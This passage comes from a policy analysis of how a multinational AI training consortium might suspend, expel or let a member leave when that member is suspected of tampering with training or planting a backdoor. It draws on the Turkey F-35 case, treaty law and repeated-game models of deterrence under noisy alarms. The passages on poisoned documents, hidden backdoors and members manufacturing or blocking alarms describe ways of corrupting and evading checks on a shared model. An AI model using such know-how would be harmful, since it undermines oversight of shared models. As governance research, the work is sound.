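The F-35 is a fighter jet that several countries develop and build together under American leadership, so it is a closer parallel to a shared training run than an inspection agency is. Turkey joined the programme in 2002 and planned to buy up to 100 aircraft. Turkish companies made more than 900 components and did an estimated 6–7% of the programme's industrial work (Newdick, 2026, *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*).

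Turkey also bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. The United States feared that operating it near the F-35 would help Russia learn how to detect the aircraft. The United States began by withholding equipment, and didn't have to show that Turkey had passed any secrets to Russia.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The United States stopped sending F-35 equipment to Turkey |
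| June 2019 | The Pentagon began to end Turkish pilots' training and gave Turkey until 31 July to give up the purchase |
| 12 July 2019 | The first S-400 parts arrived in Turkey |
| 17 July 2019 | The United States announced Turkey's removal from the programme |
| December 2020 | The United States imposed sanctions over the purchase |
| 2022 | The Pentagon had largely phased out Turkish suppliers |

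Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, estimated in July 2019 that moving Turkey's work to other suppliers would cost the United States $500 million to $600 million. She hoped to finish by March 2020, but it took about two years longer. For much of that time, the programme still depended on Turkish parts, even though it had removed Turkey. Turkey lost its planned fleet and billions of dollars of expected work.

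By December 2026 Turkey was still outside the F-35 programme, though it had its best chance of returning in years. In July President Trump promised to lift the 2020 sanctions (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On 1 December he said Turkey had agreed to get rid of its S-400s. *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s* (Satam, 2026) describes how this could allow Turkey to return.

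The State Department, however, told Newdick's publication that its position on Turkey's eligibility had not changed. American law forbids transferring F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400. The government must also certify to Congress that Turkey meets the conditions, and then wait before any transfer. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the United States would have to verify that the S-400s were gone. Turkey wanted to settle the matter before 2027, but nobody had announced who would take the systems.

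The condition for returning is a good model for a consortium. Officials can check whether an S-400 has left the country, and Turkey can meet the condition without confessing to anything. For B, the equivalent might be to shut down the disputed pipeline and let another member confirm the shutdown.

Even with a clear condition, the exclusion has lasted more than seven years, and Turkey has made other plans. It signed for 20 Eurofighter Typhoons, obtained American approval to buy 40 new F-16s, and is developing its own fighter. B might likewise build its own model during a long suspension. Turkey's case is also easier than B's in one respect, because everybody could see the S-400s. The two governments disagreed about the risk and how to respond, but not about whether the systems existed.

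### How often suspended states return

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 488 exits from international organisations since 1914. Of these, 387 were withdrawals, leaving about a hundred suspensions. About half of the states that withdrew later returned to the same organisation.

That figure doesn't show how often suspended states return, because those states didn't choose to leave. The two researchers expect most exiting states to rejoin or gain readmission, according to *6+1 Questions* (2026), Duck of Minerva's interview about their book on exits. This suggests that suspensions are often temporary too, but the claim is much vaguer than the one about withdrawals.

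A suspended state may also return without fixing the problem. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly suspended Russia in 2014 after it annexed Crimea. Russia stopped its annual payments to the Council in 2017 and could have faced ejection for two years of non-payment. In June 2019, while Russia still held Crimea, the assembly voted 118 to 62 to clear the way for its return, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Cleared to Return to Europe's Top Rights Body* (2019). If B pays a quarter of the illustrative $10 million a day, it could put similar pressure on its partners by withholding its $2.5 million a day.

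Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in their draft that suspension alone had no effect on a country's level of democracy or the time to its next election. Handing over a log is easier than rewriting a constitution, so B might comply more readily. But a government that had planted a backdoor would have a strong reason not to comply.

#### States that leave before the vote

Suspension, or the threat of it, can also drive a member out. Greece's military government left the Council of Europe in 1969 before the other members could vote on suspending it, and Greece rejoined in 1974 after the government fell. The Maldives left the Commonwealth in 2016 under threat of suspension. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS after it suspended them, and formed their own alliance.

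States that leave still face consequences. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that political-risk firms are more likely to downgrade them and that other countries are less likely to sign treaties with them. Even so, a government may prefer announcing its own withdrawal to having others announce its suspension.

Most international organisations make a state wait six months to a year after giving notice before it can leave. A consortium could set a shorter waiting period, during which B would still be bound by the quarantine and the duty to keep logs. The agreement should keep these duties in force after B leaves, though North Korea's example shows that this may be worth little without a way to enforce it. The waiting period would also give both sides time to reconsider. By some counts, states carry out about 10% of their threats to withdraw.

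### What treaty law allows after a breach

If the members are states and their agreement is a treaty, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) supplies default rules. A consortium of companies or universities would rely on contract law instead.

Under Article 60, a material breach means either repudiating the treaty without a legal ground or violating a provision that is essential to its object or purpose. If one party to a treaty with several members commits such a breach, the others have three possible responses:

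- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend the treaty in whole or in part, or end it. They may do this only towards the state in breach or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the state in breach.
- Any other party may suspend its own part in the treaty if the breach radically changes everyone's position.

In the made-up consortium, A, C and D would all have to agree to suspend B collectively, so D could protect B by refusing. If a sabotaged model had damaged A's power grid, A could probably act alone against B as a specially affected party. A, C or D might also argue that tampering radically changes everyone's position, because each depends on the others' honesty. But a member that relied on this ground could stop paying and stop sharing with *all* its partners, which might end the consortium.

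All of these responses require a breach, which an unresolved charge of tampering doesn't establish. Refusing to hand over logs could count as a breach, particularly if the founders had written that record-keeping was essential to the treaty's purpose.

Article 57 is more useful for precautionary suspension because it lets parties suspend a treaty's operation under the treaty's own terms. The founders can therefore allow a temporary suspension that doesn't require a breach. Article 60 also leaves room for a treaty's own rules on breach, so the founders can replace its unanimity requirement.

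They would be wise to do so, because the default procedure could easily outlast a training run. Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend a treaty because of a breach must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If another state objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and another 12 months may pass before one of them can start formal conciliation.

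### Who votes

B shouldn't vote on its own case, which leaves A, C and D. If any one of them can block a decision, B needs only one ally to avoid suspension or expulsion. If two votes are enough for any measure, A and C can expel B and then D. The number of votes required could rise with the severity of the measure. Two members could suspend B's write access, all three would have to agree to a full suspension, and expulsion would also need the arbitrators' approval.

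The agreement should count votes as a share of the original membership. Otherwise, once A and C had removed B, they would hold two of the three remaining votes and could use them against D. The agreement also needs a rule for counter-accusations. If B responded to C's charge by accusing C, and every accused member had to abstain, only A and D could vote on either case. B could then take away its accuser's vote just by making an accusation. C should keep its vote on B's case unless the outside reviewers find some substance in B's charge.

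B also deserves a hearing. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States*, which examines the Council of Europe's suspension of Russia on 25 February 2022, criticises rules that gave the accused state no chance to respond and no appeal. Russia had just invaded Ukraine, so a hearing would hardly have changed the facts, but in B's case the members don't know the facts. Urgent precautions can take effect immediately, followed by a hearing within seven days, so that B can't use it to delay them.

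### When the suspect holds a veto

Fair voting rules don't help if the suspect is too powerful to outvote, as the United States would be under Forethought's draft treaty. The simplest solution is to make some consequences automatic. Under Article XIX of the IAEA's Statute, a member that owes at least two years' contributions has no vote. This rule applies without a decision by the other members, and the General Conference votes only to make an exception.

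A consortium could apply this to logs and reruns. If B missed a deadline, the system would stop sending it new checkpoints, and the other members would have to vote to restore its access early. B couldn't veto the suspension, because it would take effect without a vote. This works only if a clock or program can verify the event that triggers the suspension and B doesn't control the system that cuts it off.

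A member can also have a veto in practice. If B owns most of the chips, the others may have nowhere else to train. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2019) found in *Credible Commitments?* that organisations tend to shield geopolitically important states from suspension, especially those with large oil reserves. Computing power could easily protect a member of an AI consortium in the same way. The other members could still withhold their money, data and staff, but this would hurt them too.

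The F-35 partners could replace Turkey because it did a small share of the work and they had years to find new suppliers. A consortium could prepare for suspending a member by capping each member's share of the machines and keeping a second team able to run each pipeline. Both measures cost money in every run, even those without a dispute.

### The weights B already has

Under Article XII.C, the IAEA can call for the return of materials and equipment. This remedy would work less well for weights than for uranium, because B could return one copy and keep another. The United States had a much stronger position with Turkey's first F-35s, which were still on American soil when it removed Turkey from the programme. A consortium that wants this kind of control has to keep the weights locked up from the beginning.

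If B already has a copy, ordering it to delete the file would achieve little, because nobody could confirm the deletion. The order might also shut down hospitals that depend on the model and give B a reason to leave. The IAEA Board spared medical projects when it cut off assistance to North Korea, and a consortium could make a similar exception by letting B keep using versions it had deployed before the dispute, provided they came from a checkpoint that all four members had signed.

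The quarantine would still cover the day 60 and day 80 checkpoints. The other members can't easily check what B does with its own copies, but they could encourage it to be honest. They could restore B's suspended rights in full if it registered its copies and kept records of their use, and treat any hidden copy that came to light as a serious breach.

Treaty law gives some support to both sides. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, ending a treaty doesn't cancel rights that the parties acquired while carrying it out, unless they agreed otherwise. B could therefore argue that it may keep a copy it received lawfully. Under Article 72, states must avoid acts that would obstruct a suspended treaty's return to operation. Publishing the shared weights would clearly be such an act, and the founders could reasonably let the others skip the milder steps and fully suspend B if it did that.

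## How hard to punish on uncertain evidence

Short suspensions may not deter tampering, but long ones will shut innocent members out for years because of false alarms. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, mostly in cartels, whose members also profit from cooperating and can't see each other cheat.

Even a precaution taken without blaming anyone can deter tampering, because it leaves B worse off. The deterrent effect depends only on how much B loses, and game theorists would call the precaution a punishment whatever the other members intended.

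### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, describe a group of firms that agree to produce less than they otherwise would, which keeps the price high. Each firm sees its own output and the market price, but not how much the others produce. If the price falls, either somebody has secretly overproduced or customers are buying less. The firms handle this with a simple rule:

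1. They agree on a trigger price.
2. While the price stays above it, each firm produces its agreed share.
3. If the price falls below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods.
4. They then return to the agreement.

If the firms choose the trigger and the length of the price war well, none of them ever cheats, because the extra profit isn't worth the extra risk of a price war. Demand still drops occasionally, so price wars still happen. The firms know that nobody cheated, but they go through with each price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, none of them would have a reason to hold back its output.

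In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling low enough to trigger a price war in any normal week, and each war lasts ten weeks. The firms have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in price wars, even though none of them cheats. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

If consortium members A, C and D waive the suspension whenever they think B is probably innocent, they deter only the clumsiest tampering, since a careful saboteur will usually look innocent. An alarm therefore has to trigger the precautions automatically, whichever member it concerns, although an unresolved charge still doesn't justify a fine.

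The cartel's firms punish everybody because they have no way to single out a suspect. In the made-up dispute, the alarm pointed to B's pipeline, and a consortium with that kind of evidence should aim its sanctions at the suspect rather than at every member. In *Strike one hundred to educate one*, a laboratory experiment, Chapkovski (2021) tested sanctions on a whole group for one member's failure to contribute. They were ineffective overall, and most participants thought them unfair.

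The firms also all watch the same price, so they know when to act. If only C can see an alarm, perhaps because it came from a spy, the other members don't have that shared signal. No firm can gain by abandoning a price war early, but the members who suspend B may lose its money and staff, so they will be tempted to make an exception.

### A small model of suspension

A simple model makes the trade-off easier to see. All its numbers are illustrative.

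Membership is worth 1 per quarter to B. B values each quarter at 95% of the one before it, so permanent membership with no alarms would be worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20. In any quarter, a member has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm if it is honest and a 50% chance if it tampers. After an alarm, B spends T quarters suspended, which are worth nothing to it, and then returns with full rights.

Let V be the value of membership to an honest member that isn't suspended. It gets 1 now. Next quarter it either still has a membership worth V or begins a suspension and has to wait T quarters for one:

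V = 1 + 0.95 × (0.95 × V + 0.05 × 0.95^T × V)

Solving for V gives

V = 1 / (1 − 0.95 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95^T))

Tampering raises the chance of an alarm by 45 percentage points, and an alarm costs B the share 1 − 0.95^T of its future membership. B will therefore tamper only if it can gain more than

0.95 × 0.45 × (1 − 0.95^T) × V

| Response to an alarm | Value of membership, V | Largest one-time gain deterred | Share of time an honest member is suspended |
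|---|---|---|---|
| 4 quarters' suspension | 17.0 | 1.35 | 17% |
| 12 quarters' suspension | 13.9 | 2.74 | 38% |
| Expulsion | 10.3 | 4.38 | All of it after the first alarm |

The gains are measured in quarters of membership, so a four-quarter suspension deters B from tampering unless tampering is worth more to B than about four months of membership. Tripling the suspension only doubles the deterrent, partly because B cares less about distant quarters and partly because the prospect of such long suspensions makes membership less valuable, so B has less to lose.

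Expulsion after one alarm deters the most, but it would destroy the consortium. An innocent member has a 64% chance of being expelled within five years (20 quarters). If all four members are honest and their false alarms are independent, the chance that all four remain after that time is 1.7%, and the average number remaining is 1.4.

### Longer suspensions or better evidence

An honest member loses 20 − V because of false alarms. In every row of the table, that loss is 2.22 times the gain deterred. This is no coincidence. If R is the chance of an alarm under tampering divided by the chance under honesty (here 50% divided by 5%, or 10), the model gives

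loss to an honest member = gain deterred × 20 / (R − 1)

The length of the suspension doesn't appear in this formula. Longer suspensions deter larger gains, but honest members lose just as much for each unit of deterrence. Only better evidence reduces that loss. If B can plant a backdoor that no feasible test finds, R is 1 and no suspension will deter B.

A consortium can improve the evidence by investigating each alarm before imposing a long suspension. Suppose the review clears four out of five honest members and wrongly clears one out of five tamperers. The chance of suspension then falls from 5% to 1% for an honest member and from 50% to 40% for a tamperer, so R rises to 40.

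| Response after the review | Value of membership, V | Largest one-time gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 4 quarters' suspension | 19.3 | 1.33 |
| 12 quarters' suspension | 18.4 | 3.13 |
| Expulsion | 16.8 | 6.23 |

With the review, a 12-quarter suspension deters more than it does without one and harms honest members about a quarter as much. Expulsion with the review leaves honest members almost as well off as four-quarter suspensions without it, and deters more than four times as much. But an innocent member still has an 18% chance of being expelled within 20 quarters, a risk few governments would accept when they join.

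Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, showed that the best version of Green and Porter's cartel can work with only two levels of output. Pearce's explanation, quoted in the blog post *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), is that punishing a wider range of signals more mildly is usually wasteful, because the wider range distinguishes good behaviour from bad less reliably. It is better to ignore weak signals and punish severely after the most incriminating ones.

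This is an argument against a ladder of suspensions, at least as a deterrent. If a missing log is weak evidence, a small penalty for every missing log mostly hurts honest members. The mild steps are justified only if they protect the model or produce better evidence, and extra review of B's changes can do both.

The members can also reduce the temptation to tamper. In Green and Porter's model, firms that choose the best trigger strategy accept somewhat lower profits in normal times in exchange for fewer or shorter price wars. A consortium could similarly accept slower work by requiring a second member's engineers to approve every change. This would make tampering harder, so a shorter suspension may be enough to deter it.

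The members need only rough values for the two alarm rates. They could estimate the chance of catching real tampering by having a small team secretly plant harmless changes in a test run. The false alarm rate is harder to measure because nobody can be sure which past alarms were false.

### What a second alarm adds

An alarm is ten times as likely from a tampering member as from an honest one, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of tampering by ten. If the members start by thinking there is a 10% chance that B tampered, the odds are 1 to 9. One alarm makes them 10 to 9, a probability of 53%, and a second makes them 100 to 9, or 92%.

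| Independent alarms | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 53% | 9% |
| Two | 92% | 50% |
| Three | 99% | 91% |

At 53%, B is almost as likely to be innocent as guilty, so expelling it would be hard to justify. At 92%, the others have much better grounds for a harsh response, which is the argument for escalating after repeated alarms. The second column shows that when nobody had much reason to suspect a member beforehand, its guilt remains uncertain even after two alarms.

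Quiet quarters count as evidence too. A member that keeps tampering gets through a quarter without an alarm 50% of the time, and an honest one 95% of the time. After one alarm, the suspicion of B is 53%, and four quiet quarters bring it down to 8%, lower than it was at the start. But those quarters are evidence only if B is working during them, since it has no chance to tamper if the others have shut it out completely. Keeping B at work under extra review gives an innocent member a way to rebuild trust, though quiet quarters don't rule out that B tampered once and stopped.

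Old alarms should expire. If the members expel anyone who triggers two alarms, however far apart, an innocent member has a 26% chance of expulsion within 20 quarters. Requiring the two alarms to come within four consecutive quarters lowers that chance to 11%.

#### Two alarms from one faulty detector

These calculations are invalid if the alarms share a cause. For example, B might supply medical records in an unusual format that the detector mistakes for tampering every quarter.

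If half of all false alarms have a lasting cause like this, an honest member that has triggered one alarm has about a 53% chance of triggering another next quarter, slightly more than a tamperer's 50%. A second alarm then leaves the probability that B tampered near 50%, instead of raising it to 92%. If only one false alarm in ten has a lasting cause, the second alarm raises the probability to 79%.

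Before escalating, the members should look for a second alarm that the same mistake could not have caused. A failed rerun of a training step and a suspicious passage in the data would be reasonably independent if different teams found them using different records. Two scores from the same program would not be independent, nor would alarms from two detectors that read the same corrupted log.

#### What a first alarm has to cost

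Escalating penalties are a weaker deterrent to a member that needs to tamper only once. Under one such rule, a first alarm brings only extra review, which does not reduce B's payoff, and a second alarm within the four-quarter window brings expulsion. Honest members do well under this rule, with V at 18.0. But it deters a member with a clean record only from tampering that would gain it less than 0.88, a lower threshold than under the four-quarter suspension. Once the member is under review, the threshold rises to more than 7.

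So the rule mainly discourages second attempts. The threat of expulsion will hardly deter a member from planting a backdoor that takes only one batch of poisoned documents, so the checks that follow the first alarm have to catch it.

### Forgiveness in the laboratory

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) tested how people respond to uncertain evidence of cheating. In the experiment, 384 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, a player could cooperate, giving up some payoff so that their partner gained a larger one, or defect, which left both payoffs unchanged. Each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another, so games lasted about eight rounds on average.

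In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8. Players saw what their partner did, but not what the partner had intended. Someone who meant to defect was therefore seven times as likely to end up defecting as someone who meant to cooperate, which is not far from the factor of ten in the model.

The experiment used four ratios of benefit to cost. At the lowest, 1.5, no cooperative strategy could be stable, and players cooperated 32% of the time. At 2, 2.5 and 4, stable cooperation was possible, and they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. In those three treatments, players whose partner had just defected for the first time still cooperated in 63% to 67% of cases. When there were no errors, the figure at the highest ratio was 42%. Many players said afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an accident.

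Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people had used and simulated how each would score against that mix. These are some of the results at the highest ratio:

| Strategy | When it stops cooperating | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-2-Tats | For one round, after the partner defects twice in a row | 29.67 |
| Lenient Grim 3 | Forever, after three consecutive rounds with a defection by either player | 29.23 |
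| Tit-for-Tat | For one round, after each defection by the partner | 29.01 |
| Grim | Forever, after the first defection by either player | 23.99 |
| Always defect | From the start | 21.04 |

Grim, which corresponds to expulsion after a single alarm, scored 19% less than the best of these. Lenient Grim 3, which also never resumes cooperation after a break, scored only 1.5% less than the best. Waiting for repeated bad signals made much more difference than being willing to take the partner back. The games were short, so a permanent break would have done less harm than in a consortium meant to last for years.

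Lenient players can also be exploited. A player who defected in the first round and then switched to Tit-for-2-Tats would have scored 29.73, slightly more than an honest one. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, the best cooperative strategy in use scored 5.3% less than the best strategy that opened with a defection. Hardly anybody played this way, but a government with a team of analysts is more likely to notice the opportunity than a volunteer in a 90-minute session.

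At the lowest ratio, always defecting earned the most. Leniency was worthwhile only when both sides had plenty to gain from cooperation. If a consortium's models are barely better than those a member could buy elsewhere, patience with that member may encourage abuse.

Colin Camerer and others successfully replicated the experiment in 2016, according to FORRT's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. The experiment is good evidence about people who play for small sums and know exactly how often errors occur. But one defection in the game did very little harm, and a consortium won't know its error rate.

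### Punishing by a member's record

Fudenberg's players each decided alone when to stop cooperating. A consortium would write its rules beforehand, which makes it more like the groups of farmers and fishers that the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied. These groups shared pastures, water or fishing grounds that anyone could overuse. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* recounts the ecologist Garrett Hardin's earlier argument that such groups would ruin the resource unless an outside institution controlled access or somebody privatised it. A consortium of states has no such institution above it either.

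Ostrom recommended graduated sanctions, in which a member's punishment depends on how often it has broken the rules before. She associated them with institutions that had long managed a shared resource successfully. Those institutions may have had other advantages, though, so their history alone can't show that graduated sanctions caused their success.

van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants shared a resource and could sanction each other, under either graduated or strict rules. Some groups chose the type of sanction themselves, while others had it imposed on them. Graduated sanctions sustained cooperation better than strict ones in the long term. The evidence that it helped to let groups choose was only partial.

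This supports graduated sanctions, but they respond to a member's history of breaking rules, and in an unresolved dispute nobody knows whether B has broken one. The finding applies more directly to missed deadlines for logs or reruns, which everyone can see.

In the computer simulation in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013), however, strict punishment produced more cooperation than graduated punishment when the population had a spatial structure. Simulated players contributed to a common good and punished anyone whose contribution fell below the punisher's own threshold. Players with low scores were more likely to die and be replaced. Evolution over many generations is a poor model of four governments, which can read a treaty and plan ahead, so the laboratory result seems more relevant. The simulation is still a reason not to assume that mild first steps always work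 best.

Having a written rule for when to punish may matter as much as how severe the punishment is. *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* points out that an institution in Ostrom's sense needs shared rules about when people may punish each other, as well as the power to do so. If each member of a consortium decides for itself how to respond to an alarm, B can't tell a routine precaution from the beginning of an expulsion.

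### Acts too large to deter

The repeated-game model assumes that a member would lose more in future cooperation than it could gain by cheating now. This may not hold for one large, irreversible act. Even if an alarm followed every act of tampering and never followed honest work, and every alarm led to expulsion, the threat would deter only gains worth up to 19 quarters of membership. This is because membership from next quarter onwards will be worth 20 quarters' benefits when that quarter begins, which is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19 today. Secret control of a model that runs other countries' power grids or armies could easily be worth more than that to a government. Against an attack of this size, the members have to rely on preventing access and checking the training.

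Delay weakens the threat further. A backdoor may stay hidden for years, and if the alarm comes 12 quarters later than in the model, B discounts the punishment by another 46%. The person who plants a backdoor may also have different interests from B. An engineer working for a criminal group has little reason to care whether B loses its seat, although the threat would give B a stronger reason to watch its engineers. The model also sets B's payoff after expulsion to zero, which is wrong if B leaves with a working copy.

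#### When the future gets shorter

Green and Porter assume a stable industry, where next year's cooperation is worth about as much as this year's, but AI development is not stable. Suppose there is a 10% chance each quarter that the consortium ends for an unrelated reason, such as a rival making its model obsolete. Future membership is then worth less, and expulsion after one alarm deters gains of only 2.05 instead of 4.38. In the final quarter of a project with a known end date, a member has no future membership to lose.

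The gain from tampering may also grow as the models become more capable, so a schedule of suspensions that was strict enough for the first training run could be too weak by the third. The members should recalculate the schedule before each run, while none of them is under suspicion and any of them might be the next to face an alarm.

#### When members work together

The alarm rates are fixed in the model, but members can influence them in practice. If D is B's ally and blocks half of the suspensions B would face after tampering, B's chance of punishment falls from 50% to 25%. Expulsion then deters only gains of up to 1.95. A longer penalty can't make up for this, because expulsion is already the longest one available.

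Allies could also frame an honest member by manufacturing alarms against it. If B and D doubled A's false alarm rate to 10%, the value of A's membership under one-alarm expulsion would fall from 10.3 to 6.9. A would then have less to lose, so the largest gain that the rule deters it from taking would fall from 4.38 to 2.62, making A more likely to cheat.

Requiring physical evidence, such as a mismatched hash or a failed rerun that a neutral laboratory can repeat, makes both tactics harder. It also means some real tampering will go unpunished when the only evidence is one member's word.

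## Whether easy exit holds a consortium together or breaks it

In the repeated-game model, an expelled member got nothing. If B can leave with a working copy of the weights, it loses much less by being expelled. That is fair if B is innocent, but it weakens the punishment if B planted a backdoor. In an unresolved dispute the other members don't know which is true, so a forking right makes joining the consortium safer but also makes cheating less risky. Economists and political scientists have long argued about the same trade-off in federations and treaties.

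### The case for letting members leave

The argument that exit holds a group together has four steps:

1. A state won't put money, data and staff into a project that could trap it or expel it on a false charge.
2. A right to leave with the weights limits its loss in either case.
3. The other members would lose its contributions if it left, so they have a reason to treat it fairly.
4. States therefore join more readily, and rarely use the right.

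James Buchanan and Roger Faith gave the classic version of step 3 in 1987. A majority can tax a minority only up to the point where the minority would do better on its own, so the possibility of secession limits taxes even if nobody secedes. In a consortium, the "tax" might be A's share of a rollback that only C wants. In *The Theory of 'Internal Exit', a comment on Buchanan and Faith (1987)*, Rota-Graziosi (2006) points out that Buchanan and Faith ignored how separation affects markets and private incomes. If A also lost its customers in partner countries by leaving, its threat to leave would be less believable.

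Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner's 2001 work on trade agreements supports step 1. Governments can't foresee which industries will demand protection, so they sign more readily if an escape clause lets them break a promise temporarily. Using the clause must carry a penalty, or governments would use it all the time. But the clause gives temporary relief within an agreement, so it is closer to a pause in payments than to a fork.

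Step 3 is the weak one because it works only for members whose departure would hurt the others. Jonathan Slapin makes this point about bargaining power in general in his work on international organisations. If D supplies 5% of the machines and no special data, the others may be happy to see it leave, but D is probably the member that most needs protection.

### Blackmail, withheld effort and lost critics

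In 1991 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that constitutions should not include a right to secede, because it would invite blackmail and weaken compromise. Applied to the made-up consortium, the argument is:

1. On day 80, A's departure would cost the others a quarter of their machines when they most need them.
2. A can therefore demand something unrelated to the dispute, such as extra votes.
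3. If that works, the others will try it too.
4. Members who expect such demands will prepare to leave instead of investing in the shared project.

*Political Bargaining in a Federation* supports step 4 with a model in which regions distort their own policies to improve their bargaining positions. These distortions can be so wasteful that even the minority, which the right to secede was supposed to protect, finds the federation unattractive. Consortium members might similarly keep their best engineers on their own projects or hold back data that would make their partners less dependent on them.

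A secession clause can matter even though a sovereign state can leave without one, which means the danger of blackmail exists either way. *Constitutional Secession Clauses* (Chen and Ordeshook, 1994) quotes Sunstein's objection and uses a three-player game to show why a clause can still matter. Under certain conditions, the game has two equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that no player can improve on by changing alone. In one, a disadvantaged member secedes and the others let it go. In the other, it stays because they would punish it for leaving. With a written clause, all the members know which equilibrium to expect.

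That is a good reason to write a rule, but a ban on leaving could coordinate the members just as well. National constitutions offer rough evidence. Countries with a constitutional right to secede tend to be more likely to break up, but their breakups tend to be less violent. Not addressing secession at all may be the worst choice, because each side can then claim that the law supports it. Countries with strong separatist movements may also be more likely to adopt a right to secede, so that right may not have caused the breakups.

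Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that when dissatisfied members can easily leave instead of complaining, the ones who care most about quality tend to go first. The consortium member with the best security team is the most likely to notice missing logs and the least likely to put up with them, and once it leaves, fewer people are checking. But Hirschman also recognised that a complaint carries more weight if the person making it can leave. The io.js developers got their reforms this way, although they had to start a fork first.

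Members can benefit from believing that the group will last. A, for example, won't rebuild its hospital software around a model whose makers may split next quarter. *Optimal secession rules* (Bordignon and Brusco, 2001) finds that having exit rules is best once a federation has failed, but that they may do harm beforehand if they make failure more likely and members benefit from apparent stability. It also finds that private information makes a federation harder to hold together. B may have such information about whether it tampered.

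### Adding a fork to the model

The repeated-game model can measure how far a fork limits punishment. The numbers are still illustrative, with the same alarm rates (5% a quarter for an honest member, 50% for a tampering one) and expulsion after one alarm. Now suppose that an expelled member takes a fork worth F, measured in quarters of membership. Membership is then worth

V = 1 + 0.95 × (0.95 × V + 0.05 × F)

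which gives V = (1 + 0.0475 × F) / 0.0975. Expulsion replaces V with F, so B will tamper only if it can gain more than

0.95 × 0.45 × (V − F)

| Value of the fork, F | Value of membership, V | Largest one-time gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expulsion without weights) | 10.3 | 4.38 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 3.95 |
| 6 | 13.2 | 3.07 |
| 12 | 16.1 | 1.75 |
| 18 | 19.0 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 0 |

With a fork worth 12, false alarms expel an innocent member as often as before, but the member loses only 4.1 (16.1 minus 12) each time instead of 10.3, so membership is worth more. The threat to a guilty member depends on the same loss, so the largest gain it deters also falls by 60%, from 4.38 to 1.75.

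If the fork is worth more than 20, every member should leave immediately, even an honest one that trusts its partners. Staying another quarter earns a member 1, but it loses 5% of the fork's value by delaying the fork, which is more than 1 if the fork is worth more than 20. A fork could be worth that much if, for example, the consortium bans military use and a member that leaves could ignore the ban.

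In the earlier model, honest members lost 2.22 for every unit of deterrence, however long the suspension. The fork doesn't change that ratio, so it has the same effect as a lighter penalty. For B, expulsion with a fork worth 12 is about as bad as a six-quarter suspension without a fork. The others would probably prefer the suspension, because B returns afterwards.

The fork also limits how much any other penalty can hurt B, provided that B may take it while suspended. If the fork is worth 12, B would sit out a suspension of up to five quarters but leave rather than serve a longer one, so threatening B with 12 quarters would achieve no more than threatening it with six.

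In *Valuing Exit Options*, Bednar (2006) reaches a harsher conclusion from a model of federations. Exit options of moderate value lower every government's payoff because they weaken the punishments that keep governments honest, and only options better than membership raise payoffs. The table assumes that nobody tampers, so the rise in V in every row does not contradict this result. If tampering were worth 3 to each member, punishment would still deter it when a fork is worth 6, but not when a fork is worth 12. Once members start tampering, the model they share is worth less to all of them, and V is no longer 16.1.

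### How long a copy stays valuable

Both arguments therefore depend on what a fork is worth, which depends largely on how fast it loses usefulness. For F to be 12, a copy that starts out as useful as membership can lose no more than about 3.5% of its usefulness each quarter. F falls to 4.2 if the copy loses 20% a quarter, and to 1.9 if it loses half.

Free models provide a rough check, because a copy gives its owner little advantage once anybody can download something as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match the best public proprietary ones. For each release, he looked back to the first day on which a proprietary model had reached the same score on a common index. Several flagship releases were about two to six months behind at launch:

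| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights became public |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By 3 December 2026, 29 days after its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Under this definition, any frozen model falls one day further behind each day, but the measure doesn't show how much usefulness it loses in that time. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer gap, of six to seven months, for hacking and other cyber skills.

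Suppose the consortium's model matches the best public one on the day B leaves, and B never trains it further. On this record, free models would catch up with B's copy in two to six months. If the copy is worth as much as membership for two quarters and nothing after that, F is just under 2. The table then gives V as 11.2 and the largest gain deterred as 3.95, almost the same as for expulsion without weights. So a frozen copy would do little to reassure nervous states or encourage cheats.

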